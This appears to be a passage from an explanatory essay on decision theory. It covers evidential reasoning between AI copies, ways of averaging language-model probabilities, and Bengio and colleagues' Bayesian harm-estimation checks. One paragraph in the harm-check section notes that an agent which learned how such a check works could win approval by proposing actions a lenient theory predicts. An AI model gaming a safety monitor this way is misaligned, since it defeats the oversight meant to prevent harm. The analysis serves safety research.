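The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, agents like it cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and in the other 10 per cent. Within each universe, the two agents' choices are independent, so defecting is better by 1 in both. But if the agent conditions on its own choice, the other agent is 82 per cent likely to cooperate when the first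 cooperates and 18 per cent likely when the first defects. The expected payoff is then 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting.

The probabilities are the same as the firm's, and averaging again reverses a recommendation that holds under every hypothesis. But here there is a reason for the connection, because copies of one AI model share an origin, and Meulemans and colleagues add that separately built agents may arrive at similar solutions to the same task. A causal decision theorist would still defect, even though two agents that reason this way get 2 each and two that defect get 1 each.

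They measure the strength of the connection in a universe by the logarithm of:

P(universe) ÷ (P(the agent's way of choosing) × P(the environment))

In the firm's case, each adviser's opinion corresponds to a universe with a probability of 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 2, and its base-2 logarithm is one bit. If being right about the firm were no evidence of being right about the rival, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm zero. Agents whose initial beliefs have this independence provably behave exactly like ordinary agents that update only on observations. An initial preference for simpler universes, however, provably always creates some connection, because universes that contain similar agents take less information to describe.

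The connection can also trap an agent. If an agent believes that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it never changes and so never finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic way of behaving in any deterministic environment, some initial beliefs make that behaviour look best.

These theorems concern idealised agents. Meulemans and colleagues note that current AI models also predict both actions and observations, but say that training neural networks to approximate this kind of reasoning reliably is still an open problem.

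They disagree with Ortega and colleagues about whether to keep P(act) in the formula, although Hutter is an author of both papers. The answer seems to depend on whose behaviour P(act) describes. In the box example, it describes an expert who knew where the prize was, and the imitator doesn't choose for the expert's reasons. For the copies, it describes the agent itself. An act is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis correctly describes how that agent comes to act. Ines's and Paul's forecasts of advertising were about the firm's managers, so if a program makes the decision instead, it should ignore them.

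### Averaging the outputs of language models

Developers who combine language models can average their probabilities or average the logarithms of their probabilities. With rescaling, the second method gives a logarithmic pool. They must also decide whether to average over whole answers or one word at a time. (Language models actually produce *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.)

Suppose two models, one with Ines's opinions and one with Paul's, write short answers that state the firm's act and the rival's move. The first column of the table uses the main example. The other two use the newspaper example, in which the advisers disagree only about when the newspaper will run a story. Each entry is the probability that the rival withdraws if the firm advertises. If the firm doesn't advertise, the probability is one minus that entry.

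| What the developer averages | Main example: act, then rival | Newspaper example: act, rival, then story | Newspaper example: act, story, then rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of whole answers | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-probabilities of whole answers | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Probabilities, word by word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Log-probabilities, word by word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If the firm's choice should stay irrelevant, the correct figure is 0.5 throughout, but none of the four methods always gives it. Averaging word by word does when the rival's move comes straight after the firm's act. If the story comes in between, the result changes, because the weights stay fixed even though the story favours one model over the other. This can reverse a recommendation. If a supplier pays the firm 1 to advertise, both models value advertising at 6 and not advertising at 5, but averaging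 their probabilities word by word gives 5.05 for advertising and 5.95 for not advertising.

As with forecasting groups, it is safer to average each model's probability of withdrawal under each act.

The models may instead only name the act they recommend. If every model is more likely to answer "wait" than "advertise", both kinds of average keep that ranking, provided the developer averages the probabilities of whole recommendations. If recommendations are several words long, averaging word by word can change the ranking, for the same reason as in the two-month campaign. Averaging these probabilities is more like taking a vote, because a model's probability of recommending an act is not its estimate of the act's value.

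Averaging the logarithms also gives a nearly certain model something close to a veto, which is useful if the other model is about to issue a dangerous command.

### Pooled estimates of harm

A safety check can estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and reject the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories behind such an estimate to a committee in which one member is right but no one knows which. The committee can average its members' estimates, but the average may be too low if the member who is right is in the minority.

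The average can also go wrong if the proposal itself changes the weights. Suppose a check gives equal weight to two theories, which also predict how likely the agent is to propose the action rather than wait:

| | Harm if the agent acts | Harm if it waits | Chance that it proposes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient theory | 2% | 1% | 90% |
| Strict theory | 30% | 29% | 10% |
| Average with fixed weights | 16% | 15% | |
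| Average re-weighted by the agent's choice | 4.8% | 26.2% | |

Under both theories, acting adds one percentage point of risk. With a limit of 5 per cent, acting passes the re-weighted check and waiting fails it. Both options fail the check with fixed weights.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, given the data so far, the proposed action is independent of which theory is true. A developer could easily break this assumption by accident, because in one of their set-ups a theory describes both the results and the behaviour that produced the data. The assumption may also be false, such as when the agent has inspected a site that the check has no information about. Even then, treating proposals as evidence would be risky, because an agent that had learned how the check works could win approval by choosing actions that the lenient theory predicts. No experiment has tested this,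 but it follows from the formula.

Averaging log-odds is a poor choice here even with fixed weights. If one model puts the risk at 50 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, the result is about 1 per cent, so one overconfident model can cancel a serious warning.

Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules and prove a guarantee for each. Both guarantees assume that the true theory has some weight from the start:

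- *The most worrying plausible theory*: for each action, find the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm, and use that theory's estimate. If observations are independent draws from the same process, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk.
- *The highest estimate in a set*: keep every theory whose weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of itself and all more plausible theories, and use the highest estimate among them. If the fraction is small enough, the true risk is very likely never to exceed this estimate, even if observations are not independent.

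Until there is enough data, the first rule can reverse a unanimous ranking. Suppose the harm from two actions is 4 and 3 per cent under a theory with a weight of 0.9, and 30 and 29 per cent under a theory with a weight of 0.1. For the first action, the products of weight and harm are 0.036 and 0.030, so the rule uses the first theory's figure of 4 per cent. For the second action, they are 0.027 and 0.029, so the rule uses the second theory's figure of 29 per cent. A check with a limit of 5 per cent would then approve the action that is more dangerous under both theories. The second rule can't reverse a unanimous ranking, because it uses the same set of theories for every action.

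Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation of 10,000 episodes, in which an agent chose among ten options and a deadly explosion occurred whenever a reward exceeded a threshold. Averaging prevented all deaths when the limit on estimated harm was low, but allowed many when it was higher. The second rule led to few deaths with a large set of theories, but it rejected almost every action. With a medium-sized set, it performed much like averaging. The agent based its choices only on what it had already seen, so each choice had the same probability under every theory, and the re-weighting problem could not appear in the experiment.
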